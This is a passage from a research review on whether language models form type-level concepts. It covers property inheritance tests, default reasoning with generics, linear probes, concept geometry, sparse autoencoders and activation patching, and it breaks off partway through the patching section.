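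One of the failures complicates the advice to stay close to instances. In 143 questions, the models had to suggest how to improve a robot's performance, and the right answer was always a single wrong setting on that robot. For instance, its controller might be set for no load when the robot was carrying 1.5 kilograms. GPT-5.1 usually listed eight to 12 changes that often help robots, such as lowering the acceleration, without identifying what was wrong with the robot in the question. It got full marks once, and the other five models never did. The instance-level problem was clearly hard, although part of the difficulty came from having to find the answer in long tables of sensor readings.

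*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of general industrial knowledge. A language model wrote its 43,282 questions from passages in standards, textbooks and research papers, and they range from recalling a definition to diagnosing a fault. Reviewers removed 745 questions that only someone with the source document could answer. This took out many questions tied to one particular text and left general knowledge about machines and processes. The benchmark therefore tests knowledge of types, but only types that people have already described in writing, so a model can do well without learning a type from instances.

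*EngTrace* (2025), whose tests include newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, generates its problems from templates, so it can produce many instances of the same kind of problem. This would suit a test of type-level concepts well, because researchers could count how often a model solves every instance of a template. However, the kinds of problem come from established engineering, and all of them may have been in a model's pre-training data. *EngDesign* (2025) asks for open-ended designs and checks them in simulations, which tests whether a design works but not whether the model has a reusable concept behind it.

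Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original test on current models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, lists Wrenchmark among engineering benchmarks. The 2025 scores probably understate what newer models can do. In a test of mechanical modelling, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that scores for models with downloadable weights kept rising with size and release date.

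Rerunning the test might reveal little about the strongest models, since GPT-4o already had little room to improve on the type-level questions. Robots and conveyors also appear in every large model's pre-training data. A harder version could describe unfamiliar machines, such as stations D1 to D3, which hold cartons until a row is full, and then ask how another station, D4, will behave when only half a row has arrived.

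## Do models pass properties from a type to its members?

Researchers can rule out answers from memory by describing unfamiliar machines or by inventing properties. Suppose a model reads that conveyors are "daxable", a made-up word. If it concludes that conveyor C5 is daxable, it has applied a property of the type to a member, which is called inheritance. If it reads only that conveyor C3 is daxable and concludes that C5 probably is too, it has generalised from one member to another, which is called property induction. Since no training text mentions whether C5 is daxable, the answer has to come from how the model relates C5 to C3 and to conveyors in general.

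Property induction is the riskier of the two, because C3 might be the only daxable conveyor in the plant. Sobotka and colleagues, who study how property induction develops during training, describe it as graded, meaning a learner extends a new property more strongly to closely related things than to distantly related ones.

A test can show different things depending on which part of it is invented. If the property is invented and the animals are real, the model has to supply the fact that a robin is a bird. If the animal is invented and the property is real, the text can include the fact that the new animal is a robin, and the model has to supply the fact that robins fly. If everything is invented, the text must also include the rules, and a model can succeed without having learned any type in training.

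### An invented animal and a distractor

In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested 22 language models using invented animals and real properties. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to a phrase such as "can fly" after two different beginnings, rather than asking it questions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model reads first | What it should find more likely | Average accuracy |
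|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A robin can fly, rather than a penguin | 67.1% |
| A wug is a robin (or a penguin) | The wug can fly if it is a robin | 68.9% |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. | The wug can fly, rather than the dax | 59.2% |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. | The wug can fly, rather than the dax | 47.2% |

In the second row, the models did as well with the wug as with real animals, but this may not be inheritance, because a model could get these right just by associating the word "robin" with the word "fly". The last two rows include both real animals, so the model has to keep track of which new animal is the robin. When the penguin came last, the average was no better than chance.

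Among models that predict text from left to right, as current chatbots do, the larger ones did worse in that last case. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 26 points below chance, even on properties it had matched to the right real animal. It usually gave the property to whichever new animal the text introduced last. Some of the correct answers are also doubtful evidence of inheritance. When models wrongly preferred the penguin as the flier, they still gave the wug the right property 41% of the time, which they can't have inferred from a fact they got wrong.

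Later work suggests that part of the failure came from the form of the test. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models up to six worked examples before the distractor problems. Accuracy rose to about the level of the models' knowledge of real animals. They then rephrased each problem as a question, such as which of the two new animals has a flat tail. The right answer in the worked examples was always in the same position, either first or last. Several models copied that position and did badly when the test put the right animal in the other one. Four models with extra training in following instructions stayed above chance, although one, OLMo-7B-Instruct, favoured the first animal regardless of the examples.

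Newer models are much less likely to change a correct answer when told an irrelevant fact. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) built family trees of invented categories and told models new facts one at a time, some of them about a branch that had nothing to do with the question. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these irrelevant facts, but GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%.

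### Category membership or resemblance

A model could keep track of names without using categories. Robins resemble most other birds, so a model that only transferred properties between similar things would usually give robins the properties of birds. It would make mistakes with penguins, which are less typical birds, and bees, which resemble birds in some ways but aren't birds.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, built their test around such cases. They used two similarity scores, one based on people's judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out and the other on how words are used in text. On the first, an eagle scores 0.95 for similarity to birds, a bee 0.92, a penguin 0.82 and a cabinet 0.08, so the bee ranks above the penguin.

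The researchers asked four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, questions of the form "if birds are daxable, are penguins daxable?" Each score was based on 4,032 pairs, half of which paired a category with a member and half with a non-member. Half of the non-members were the most similar ones available. The models' answers agreed with category membership in 79% to 85% of pairs when the choice of non-members was based on human judgements, and in 84% to 90% when it was based on word use. When the question switched to a different made-up property halfway through, the right answer was always no. Llama 3 8B answered correctly 98% of the time and the other three models 83% to 89%, so the models usually weren't just reacting to the two nouns.

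Similarity also mattered. A model's probability of answering yes correlated with the similarity score at 0.59 to 0.68 when the score came from human judgements, and at 0.26 to 0.42 when it came from word use. Some of that correlation reflects membership, because members tend to resemble their category more than non-members do. Dissimilar members and similar non-members are therefore more informative cases. On average, the models mostly leaned towards yes for dissimilar members and towards no for similar non-members. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which leaned towards yes for similar non-members when the score came from human judgements.

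Rodriguez and colleagues also looked inside the models, using a form of activation patching. They trained a procedure to find the part of the activations that carries the judgement "this is a kind of that", then copied only that part from one prompt into another. For instance, copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from no to yes. At the best location in each model, this worked as predicted in 80% to 85% of test cases based on human similarity judgements, but in only 63% to 67% when all the members were dissimilar and all the non-members similar.

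Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the models. That seems right, but the models' ordinary answers were also less reliable on these difficult pairs, so some drop was likely regardless of what the activations contained.

People are sensitive to similarity too. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. If this sensitivity proved that a learner had no types, it would also prove that people have none. Sloman came close to accepting that conclusion about people, suggesting that they may compare similarities instead of consulting a stored system of categories. The human evidence therefore removes one argument against types in models, but it doesn't show that models have them.

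Sloman did not test whether people pass a property to non-members, such as from birds to bats. People may use membership to decide whether a property carries over at all, and similarity to decide how confident to be. The average answers of three of the four models roughly fit that description.

Hesitating over penguins can also be good reasoning. The premise was "birds are daxable", not "all birds are daxable", and an unusual bird is more likely than a typical one to be an exception. The same reasoning doesn't justify concluding that bees are daxable because birds are. A model that does so is over-generalising, which is better evidence of a weak type-level concept than doubt about penguins is.

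### All bears, bears and some bears

A sentence such as "bears have the T9 hormone", with no word like "all" or "some", is a generic. In 2002, the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues found that adults and children aged four and over were most willing to attribute the property to a new bear after hearing about "all bears", less willing after the generic, and least willing after hearing about "some bears". In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated the experiment with ten vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, because the original had used pictures.

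Like Gelman's team, they began with pretests, because a model that can't recognise a bear or doesn't understand "all" could reproduce the human order by accident, or fail to reproduce it for an irrelevant reason.

The first pretest used five photographs of each of 1,222 categories. For each photograph, the model had to answer yes to the right category and no to three wrong ones, so a photograph of an aardvark might come with questions about an aardvark, a cougar, a panda and stained glass. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, answering all 20 questions correctly for 66% of the categories, while the weakest model did so for 15%. Most errors were yes answers to a wrong category similar to the right one.

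The second pretest covered "all" and "some", in pictures and in short word problems. If a table holds 12 red blocks and 8 blue ones, some of the blocks are red but not all. Many models got this right but failed a simpler case, answering that not all the blocks were red when told that 20 of the 20 were. Only Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect on every kind of question. They had also been among the best at recognising categories, so the researchers used only these two models in the main experiment.

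The main experiment used 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories, all of which both models had recognised without error. The properties were invented, and half sounded scientific, like the T9 hormone. The picture version paired a statement about bears with a photograph of a bear, and the model had to answer whether that bear had the property. The text version used the phrase "my bear" instead of a photograph. Across 72,000 questions, both models followed the human order, with and without pictures.

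Generics about inanimate things had less effect on what models inferred about individual members. If the same holds for machines, a model may be less likely to infer that conveyor C5 is daxable from "conveyors are daxable" than to infer that a new bear is daxable from "bears are daxable". Padmanabhan and colleagues knew of no similar test on people, so it is unclear whether people would show the same difference.

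The order could simply reflect the different words used in the three statements. To test this, the researchers added a second wording for each: "every bear" for "all bears", "certain bears" for "some bears", and "a bear" for the generic. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B each statement without a question and compared the activations at the end of the sentence. In the early layers, the statements were mixed together. From about layer 13 of 36, they began to group by what a reader can conclude from them, and the grouping was clearest around layer 18. "Every bear is daxable" was close to "all bears are daxable" and separate from "a bear is daxable", even though its wording is much closer to "a bear is daxable".

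This is a good sign of invariance, with some limits. The grouping appears in a two-dimensional summary of the activations, but the model may not use it when it answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test this by altering the activations to see whether the answers changed. Both successful models belong to the same family, and the other eight were not included in the main experiment. The study shows that a model can learn the human order from text and images, but not how common this is.

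### Generics and their exceptions

Much of what a model reads about types comes as generics, statements about a type with no quantifier such as "all" or "most", which are hard to learn from. *MGEN* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2025) found more than three million generics in about 50 million documents of the kind used to train language models, counting only those at the start of a sentence. People accept "Ravens are black" although albino ravens exist, and "Ticks carry Lyme disease" although few ticks do. Yet most people would reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. All three sentences have the same grammar, so a model has to work out from other evidence how many members a generic covers.

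Someone who hears that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they should withdraw the conclusion but keep the belief that birds fly. Logicians call this default reasoning. It differs from deduction, in which a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. One was the penguin case, in which the narrower type overrides the wider one. In another, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both, so the right response is to draw no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist. Each pattern had 20 versions with familiar kinds and 20 matching versions with invented kinds such as "zarpies". Models responded to the two sets in nearly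 the same way, so their answers depended more on the form of the argument than on what they had learned about the familiar kinds.

On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time and GPT-4 93.5%, but seven models were close to chance and three were far below it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 percentage points among models that had scored above 75%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read some of the wrong answers and found that models had treated a single exception as refuting the generic, or had rejected a reasonable conclusion because it was not certain.

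Many models also seem to read generics, such as "cats are cute", as universal statements. In an example of the simplest pattern, the premises are that cats are cute and that Chuck is a cat. Averaged over the 28 models, 80.5% of answers correctly accepted "Chuck is cute" as a reasonable conclusion. It doesn't follow *deductively*, since Chuck could be an exception, but only 25% of answers correctly rejected the deduction. When the premise became "all cats are cute", 75% correctly accepted it. On this pattern, models that were better at default reasoning tended to be worse at rejecting the deduction. The models may have taken "cats" to mean "all cats", or they may have tended to accept any argument of this shape, as Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge.

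This may not contradict the bears study, in which two models did separate "bears" from "all bears", because the studies measured different things. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 95% after "all bears" and 80% after "bears", the bears study would detect the difference, but a test that records only yes or no would not. The two Qwen models in the bears study had also passed a strict test on the word "all", and the 28 models in the other study date from 2023 and 2024.

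### Over-generalising and failing to withdraw

Reading a generic too strongly leads to over-generalisation, and larger models do not necessarily avoid it. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested ten sizes of Pythia and two of the more recent OLMo 3, none of them trained to follow instructions. For each of 199 pairs of a category and a typical feature, such as airplanes and "fast", it measured how strongly a model favoured the feature after different sentence openings. "Fast" should be more likely after "red airplanes are" than after "airplanes with broken engines are", because colour, unlike broken engines, doesn't affect speed.

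At every size, the models got this comparison right between 45% and 58% of the time, which is close to guessing. They did even worse when one of the contexts was an outright contradiction. In at least three-quarters of cases, they failed to favour "fast" more after "airplanes with broken engines" than after "slow airplanes", perhaps because "slow" makes its opposite more likely as the next word. Large models also did worse than small ones with helpful contexts, such as a strong engine. The smallest Pythia favoured a feature more strongly after a helpful context for 82% of pairs, while the largest models did so for about half.

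One result in the study did improve with model size, and in models of a few billion parameters, "fast" was almost always at least about as likely after "airplanes" as after "red airplanes". This is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because a model that barely extended the property to red airplanes would show the same pattern. The test also measures only how a model continues a sentence, so a current chatbot might do better if asked directly about a plane with a broken engine.

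Over-generalisation does the most obvious harm when the type is a group of people. In the work by Mun and colleagues, the three pairs that both model families handled worst included "Japanese people" and "hardworking". Models are trained on many statements of this sort. In the generics that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues collected, "people" was the most common word apart from function words.

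A conversation can also reveal an exception after a model has drawn its conclusion. DERELAB tests this by adding a fact that cancels an earlier one, as when someone says that C5 is a gravity conveyor after the model has concluded that it has a motor. All of its categories are invented, so it tests how models handle stated rules, not types they learned in training. On the inheritance problems, GPT-5.1 answered 93% to 97% of the easier questions correctly and 70% to 80% of the harder ones. It did much worse on chains of default rules about individual objects, at 64% and 55%.

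The main difficulty was giving up a conclusion. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted under a default rule, its next answer was correct only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, nearly always revised its conclusion in inheritance problems. With default rules it did so only 20% of the time, even though, when asked separately about the same facts, it correctly said in 95% of cases that they weakened the conclusion.

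Extended reasoning helped Qwen3-32B with the default rules. Without it, the model was 67 percentage points more accurate when a new fact supported its earlier answer than when the fact defeated it. Extended reasoning reduced this gap to less than one point. Kirkpatrick and Sterken had found that step-by-step reasoning usually made results worse, but their problems needed only one step and most of their models had no special training in reasoning. The problems from Sadhu and colleagues require a model to keep track of many facts, so there is more for extra reasoning to help with.

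Recent models still struggle when many rules and exceptions interact. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems in which one argument can defeat another and a third can restore the defeated one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved 57.5% of the problems in the simplest group and 35% in the most complex. After training on problems that a program could check, Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, solved 53% of new ones, up from 20%. It also improved on arrangements of rules that were not in its training data.

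## Can a type be read from a model's activations?

A model's answers are an imperfect guide to its concepts, so researchers also look for types in its activations. They most often use linear probes, the kind of simple classifier that picked out robot faults in *FactoryBench*.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model represents conveyors as a type. Building a probe takes four steps:

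1. **Collect activations.** The engineer runs the model on a few thousand sentences about machines and saves one vector per sentence from a chosen layer. This can be the vector at the last token, which can carry information from the whole sentence, or the average over all the tokens.
2. **Label them.** Each vector gets a 1 if its sentence is about a conveyor and a 0 if it is about some other machine.
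3. **Fit the probe.** The engineer sets some of the vectors aside and has a program search for the weights that best separate the 1s from the 0s among the rest.
4. **Test it.** The engineer measures how often the probe is right on the vectors set aside.

For a vector *h*, the probe calculates:

*p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))*

The term *w · h* is the sum of the numbers in the vector, each multiplied by its own weight. *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the sentence is about a conveyor. Fitting changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model. With several types, the probe computes one score per type and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

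The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the type from scattered clues. A weighted sum can only find a distinction that is already easy to read from the vector.

Even a weighted sum can pick up accidental differences between the two sets of sentences. If the sentences about conveyors come from maintenance logs and the others from sales brochures, a probe that detects the style of a log will score well. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, guard against this with matched pairs. They took short passages from old books as templates and had a language model imitate each one twice, once with a concept such as ambition and once without it. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah needs the followers to see something. In Llama-3-8B, probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy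 all scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, except at the model's input, where the vector represents only the last token.

### What the test split decides

A probe's score also depends on which vectors the engineer sets aside for testing. Suppose the sentences come from the records of 200 conveyors, named "conveyor C1" to "conveyor C200", and of various robots and lifts. If the engineer sets aside a random fifth of the sentences, nearly every machine in the test will also appear in the sentences used to fit the probe. The probe could then get a perfect score by memorising which names had the label 1.

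Holding out every sentence about 40 of the conveyors prevents the probe from relying on memorised names, but each of those names still contains the word "conveyor". A probe that detects that word will score perfectly on the 40 held-out instances and may fail on "unit 5", the moving belt that is not called a conveyor in its manual. The perfect score would show only that the activations encode a word the model has just read.

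A stricter test also holds out the word "conveyor". The engineer could fit the probe on sentences that use the word and test it on sentences about moving belts, or on descriptions like the one of unit 5. If the probe still works, the model probably represents these machines similarly despite the different wording, which is much better evidence of a type.

### A test with directions and distances

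*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) used several splits on the same models. The researchers generated questions about 506 wards (local electoral areas) in the UK's metropolitan districts, such as whether one ward was north of another. They treated "north", "south", "east" and "west" as instances of the concept "direction", "close" and "far" as instances of "distance", and "within" and "borders" as instances of "topology". These instances are relations rather than physical things like conveyor C3, but the test works the same way.

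Other questions combined two or three concepts, such as whether one ward was both close to and west of another. Each probe used the average activations for a question to identify which of seven concepts or combinations the question was about. The researchers fitted probes for eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four from the Qwen3 family, three from Mistral and one from Llama. The table gives the probes' accuracy at each model's final layer.

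| Split | Fitted on | Tested on | Qwen3 and Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of the questions | The rest | 99.95–99.98% | 52.8–58.0% |
| New combinations | Some pairings, such as "close" with "within" | Others, such as "close" with "borders" | 99.1–99.9% | 48.5–55.4% |
| New words | North, south, close, within | East, west, far, borders | 80.4–82.9% | 22.5–29.4% |
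| New region | Wards in one region | Wards in another | 75.7–75.9% | 37.8–42.2% |

Accuracy on the random split is almost no evidence about types, because a program that only looked for words like "north" and "far" would also get nearly everything right. The new words are a better test, because a probe that had only learned to detect "north" and "south" should not reliably assign "east" to the same concept. On these words, the probes for the Qwen3 and Llama models were right about four times in five.

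Some of that success could still come from the wording. The direction questions all have the form "Is X west of Y?", so questions about the held-out directions also contain the word "of". Radouane and colleagues report no control for this, such as a classifier given the words of the question but not the model's activations.

The probe did worse on the new region than on new words, which is odd because only the ward names change. A probe that recognised the concepts, or even just the words, should do about as well there as on the random split. The five stronger models also scored within 0.2 percentage points of one another, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The drop may therefore come from the test questions rather than the models' concepts.

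The Mistral models' probe scores on the random split are a reason to doubt the researchers' conclusion that these models have a limited capacity for abstraction. Telling "north" from "far" in a familiar kind of question takes no abstraction, so a probe that is right only 53% to 58% of the time may have a technical fault. For example, the scale of the activations may have made the probe hard to fit. The Mistral models also answered the multiple-choice questions about as well as the Qwen3 models, with 53% to 56% correct compared with 50% to 56%.

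### A geometry for kinds and subkinds

A probe can show that a model separates conveyors from robots, but types also form hierarchies. A gravity conveyor is a type of conveyor, and a conveyor is a type of machine. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a way a model might represent these hierarchies.

They started with the model's last step, in which it scores each word in its vocabulary by multiplying its final vector with a fixed vector for that word. They then asked what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the final vector should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour one animal over another. Adding a vector *a* changes the log odds of "dog" against "eagle" by:

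*a · g(dog) − a · g(eagle)*

where *g* is the fixed vector of a word. For this to be zero, *a* must give the same product with "dog" as with "eagle", and the same holds for every other animal word. In this idealised picture, a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. From requirements of this kind, Park and colleagues prove that:

*animal · (bird − animal) = 0*

Two vectors whose product is zero are at right angles, or orthogonal. The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part for what distinguishes birds from other animals. This structure would make inheritance simple. If "gravity conveyor" were "conveyor" plus a perpendicular part, anything in the model that responded to the conveyor part would respond equally to gravity conveyors.

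The evidence comes from tests of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. For each concept, the researchers estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where a member should score 1 and a non-member 0, the held-out nouns in Gemma averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words' average score fell to about 0 as well.

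Changing the final vector had roughly the predicted effect too. Pushing it in the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the odds of animal words against plant words about 170-fold on average, but hardly changed the average odds of mammal words against reptile words. For a typical pair of one mammal word and one reptile word, though, the odds still changed by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

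*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, argues that the right angles would appear almost anywhere. Park and colleagues first rescale the word vectors, which pushes them towards being perpendicular. The vectors become exactly perpendicular in a space with as many dimensions as words, and then any made-up hierarchy produces the right angles. Suppose three words with perpendicular vectors of length 1 are "bleggs", and only the first is also a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its words, then *blegg · lant* and *blegg · blegg* both equal 1/3, so *blegg · (lant − blegg)* is zero whatever the words mean.

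Gemma-2B has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so this holds only approximately. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically within about 0.02 of 0, its value at a right angle. The critique reports the same patterns for nonsense categories, for joy and sadness, and for word vectors from an untrained model.

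Park replied that the plot for joy and sadness had not estimated a vector for joy, and that the predicted right angle disappeared when both vectors were used. Park agreed that the first version of the study lacked baselines and described new ones. Shuffled words still produced right angles when the child's words were a subset of the parent's, as with the bleggs. The researchers then separately sampled 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child's sample could contain words missing from its parent's. The right angles remained for the real word vectors but not for the shuffled ones. This is effectively another held-out test, because the vector for "animal" has to fit animals that were not used to estimate it. It answers the critique's main objection for nouns in WordNet.

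But the geometry could come from which words occur together, rather than from a concept of kinds. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words that occur near it. They found that words closer in WordNet's tree tend to occur together more often. In their fit, each extra step apart cut the strength of this association by about 70%. They proved that, if association falls with distance this way, the main directions of variation among the word vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. Both word2vec and Gemma 2B showed this pattern.

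So a model can acquire a tree-like geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies. The geometry can still be useful, since a learner might well discover real types from which words appear together. But we can't tell from the geometry alone whether a model has a concept of conveyors or a record of which words tend to appear around "conveyor".

Park and colleagues' method is also limited to the final layer and to concepts with single-token names. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers and longer names such as "Babe Ruth". They estimated a linear map between the vector for a member and the vector for its parent, such as "baseball player", then tested it on whole branches they had left out. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

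Averaged over five subject areas, the method picked the right parent 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, but less than 2% of the time with the parents shuffled. This is good evidence that models store known memberships in a regular way. However, the researchers used only members whose parent the model could already identify in a multiple-choice question, so the result doesn't show how models treat a new member.

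### Comparing models' categories with people's

Even a well-organised set of types may not match ours. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. An orange, for example, is a much more typical fruit than a squash.

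To test the breadth of the models' categories, Shani and colleagues grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors, using as many groups as there were human categories. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 with input vectors, which represent a word without any context, and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models 100 times its size. Word2vec came close to recent models, which fits Nava and Wyart's finding that word statistics alone contain much of this structure.

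The models' vectors matched people's typicality ratings much less well, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. They put oranges and squashes in roughly the right group but contained little information about which is the better example of a fruit.

This comparison used the input vectors, but a model may compute typicality only when it processes a sentence. In the property tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, models were more likely to extend an invented property to members that resembled their category, so their answers reflected something like typicality.

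Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two costs:

*cost = bits needed to say which category an item is in + β × average squared distance from the category's centre*

The constant *β* sets the weight of the second term. Categories derived from the models scored as more efficient than human ones, which the researchers interpret as a loss of nuance in exchange for efficiency. However, the score depends on distances between the models' vectors, and the grouping program forms groups that keep those distances small. Human categories would therefore probably look inefficient on this measure even if a model represented them quite well.

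### Sparse autoencoders and absorbed features

With a probe, the researcher has to choose a type in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring features in the activations without any labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum:

*h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Each *d* is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, or "fires". There may be tens of thousands of features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so only a few fire on any token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that make it fire. A feature that fired on C3, C5 and unit 5 but not on robot R1 would be a good candidate for a conveyor type.

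An autoencoder can find types that no one had thought to look for. But Abdelwahab and colleagues note that nobody can specify which concepts it will find. Training one can also take more than a billion examples, and researchers have to repeat it for every new model.

The penalty creates a more serious problem for types. Suppose the activations for a gravity conveyor contain a "conveyor" direction and a perpendicular "gravity" direction, each with strength 1. An autoencoder could rebuild the vector with two features, at a total strength of 2, or with one combined gravity-conveyor feature that points between the two directions, at a strength of about 1.4. If the penalty depends on total strength, it is smaller for the combined feature. The general conveyor feature then fires on every conveyor except the gravity ones. This is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general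 one on some of the inputs where the general one should fire.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) examined absorption using features for a word's first letter, where the correct answer is always known. The study used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. It also found a related effect called feature splitting, in which one feature in a small autoencoder becomes two or more in a larger one. For example, two features together detected words beginning with L much better than the best single feature did, but for N a single feature worked about as well as two. Absorption was more common in autoencoders that had more features or allowed fewer of them to fire at once.

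That last result suggests that absorption is mainly a property of the autoencoder, since changing the autoencoder's size does not change the model. In the worked example, too, the activations for every gravity conveyor contain the conveyor direction, and a linear probe could find it.

But the model's own structure makes absorption possible. Merging two features is advantageous when one never occurs without the other, and a subtype never occurs without its type. A related difficulty is that if the vector for "bird" contains the vector for "animal", the two point in similar directions and are hard to separate. Park and colleagues anticipated this and suggest looking for "animal" and "bird minus animal" instead.

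A feature's failure to activate is weak evidence that the model lacks a type. The conveyor feature failed on gravity conveyors because the autoencoder, not the model, had left them out, but someone who saw the failure might decide that the model had learned about particular machines rather than a general type.

### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe can also mislead, by finding information that the model didn't learn or doesn't use. Control tasks help with the first problem. Abdelwahab and colleagues fitted probes on random labels and on activations from random text to see whether accuracy fell. They also compressed the activations, which are vectors of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B, and found that probes with fewer than 80 weights still worked well. Probes that small have little capacity to memorise their examples.

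Training a probe on random labels and testing it on the true ones is a fairly weak control, because the probe will nearly always fail. A stricter control would give each machine's name a random label and use the same labels in the test. A probe that scored well on that test would be memorising names, so its score on real types would deserve less trust. Another control is a network with random weights, which undermined the result in *FactoryBench*.

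Failed probes also need careful interpretation, because what a model represents can depend on its task. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, had models plan how to move objects between containers. The models that did reasonably well tended to keep the information they needed to choose their next action, at the expense of a full record of where everything was. A model counting cartons might likewise represent little about conveyors at that moment, even if it could answer questions about them well.

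Controls of this kind don't show that a model uses what a probe finds. In the study by Radouane and colleagues, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B identified the concept in a question 99.95% of the time on the random split. The model answered yes-or-no questions correctly 50% of the time, which is chance, and got both a question and its opposite right in fewer than 1% of cases. Answering reliably required knowing whether the two wards were close, while the probe only had to detect that a question was about distance.

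To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it, for example by adding a concept's vector to the activations, and see whether the model's answers change. Sakata and colleagues tested both reading and changing representations on the same data. In Qwen3 14B, they identified the right parent from the activations for 80% of organisms. When they pushed the activations from one parent towards another, the new parent became more likely than the old one only 12% of the time. The model may have used a different copy of the same information, or the direction they found may only have been correlated with the one the model used.

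## Does the model use the type-level representations it holds?

Sakata and colleagues could read an organism's category from a model's activations but could rarely change it. One possible reason is that one set of components represents the type, while another produces the answer and works only for questions in a familiar form. Such a model might have a good concept of a conveyor but fail to use it when given a manual in German or a multiple-choice test.

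Researchers therefore test whether a representation is invariant separately from whether it causally influences the answer, meaning that changing the representation changes the answer. Most of this work studies relations such as "opposite of" rather than kinds of object such as conveyors. A relation can also be a type in the sense used so far, with word pairs such as hot and cold as its instances.

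### Defining invariance

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give a formal definition of invariance:

*f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T*

Here *x* is a text that expresses a concept, and *f(x)* is the representation the model computes from it. *T* is a set of changes to the text that don't change the concept, such as translating it or turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. Suppose *x* describes unit 5 as a moving belt, and a change *t* in *T* replaces that description with "conveyor". An invariant representation of the type would be the same for both texts.

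No real network satisfies the equation exactly, so researchers measure how similar the two representations are. They mostly use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A useful representation must also differ between concepts, because a vector that never changed would satisfy the equation exactly. The result also depends on what *T* contains, since a representation might stay similar under translation but not when the form of the question changes.

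### Patching, comparing and steering

Activation patching tests causal influence. Suppose one prompt contains the pairs "hot → cold" and "big → small" and then asks for the partner of "clean". A second prompt has "house → cold" and "eagle → small" instead, so nothing in it points to opposites. A researcher takes one attention head's average output on prompts of the first sort, copies it into the model's run on the second prompt, and calculates:

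*effect = P(dirty | scrambled prompt, with the copied output) − P(dirty | scrambled prompt)*

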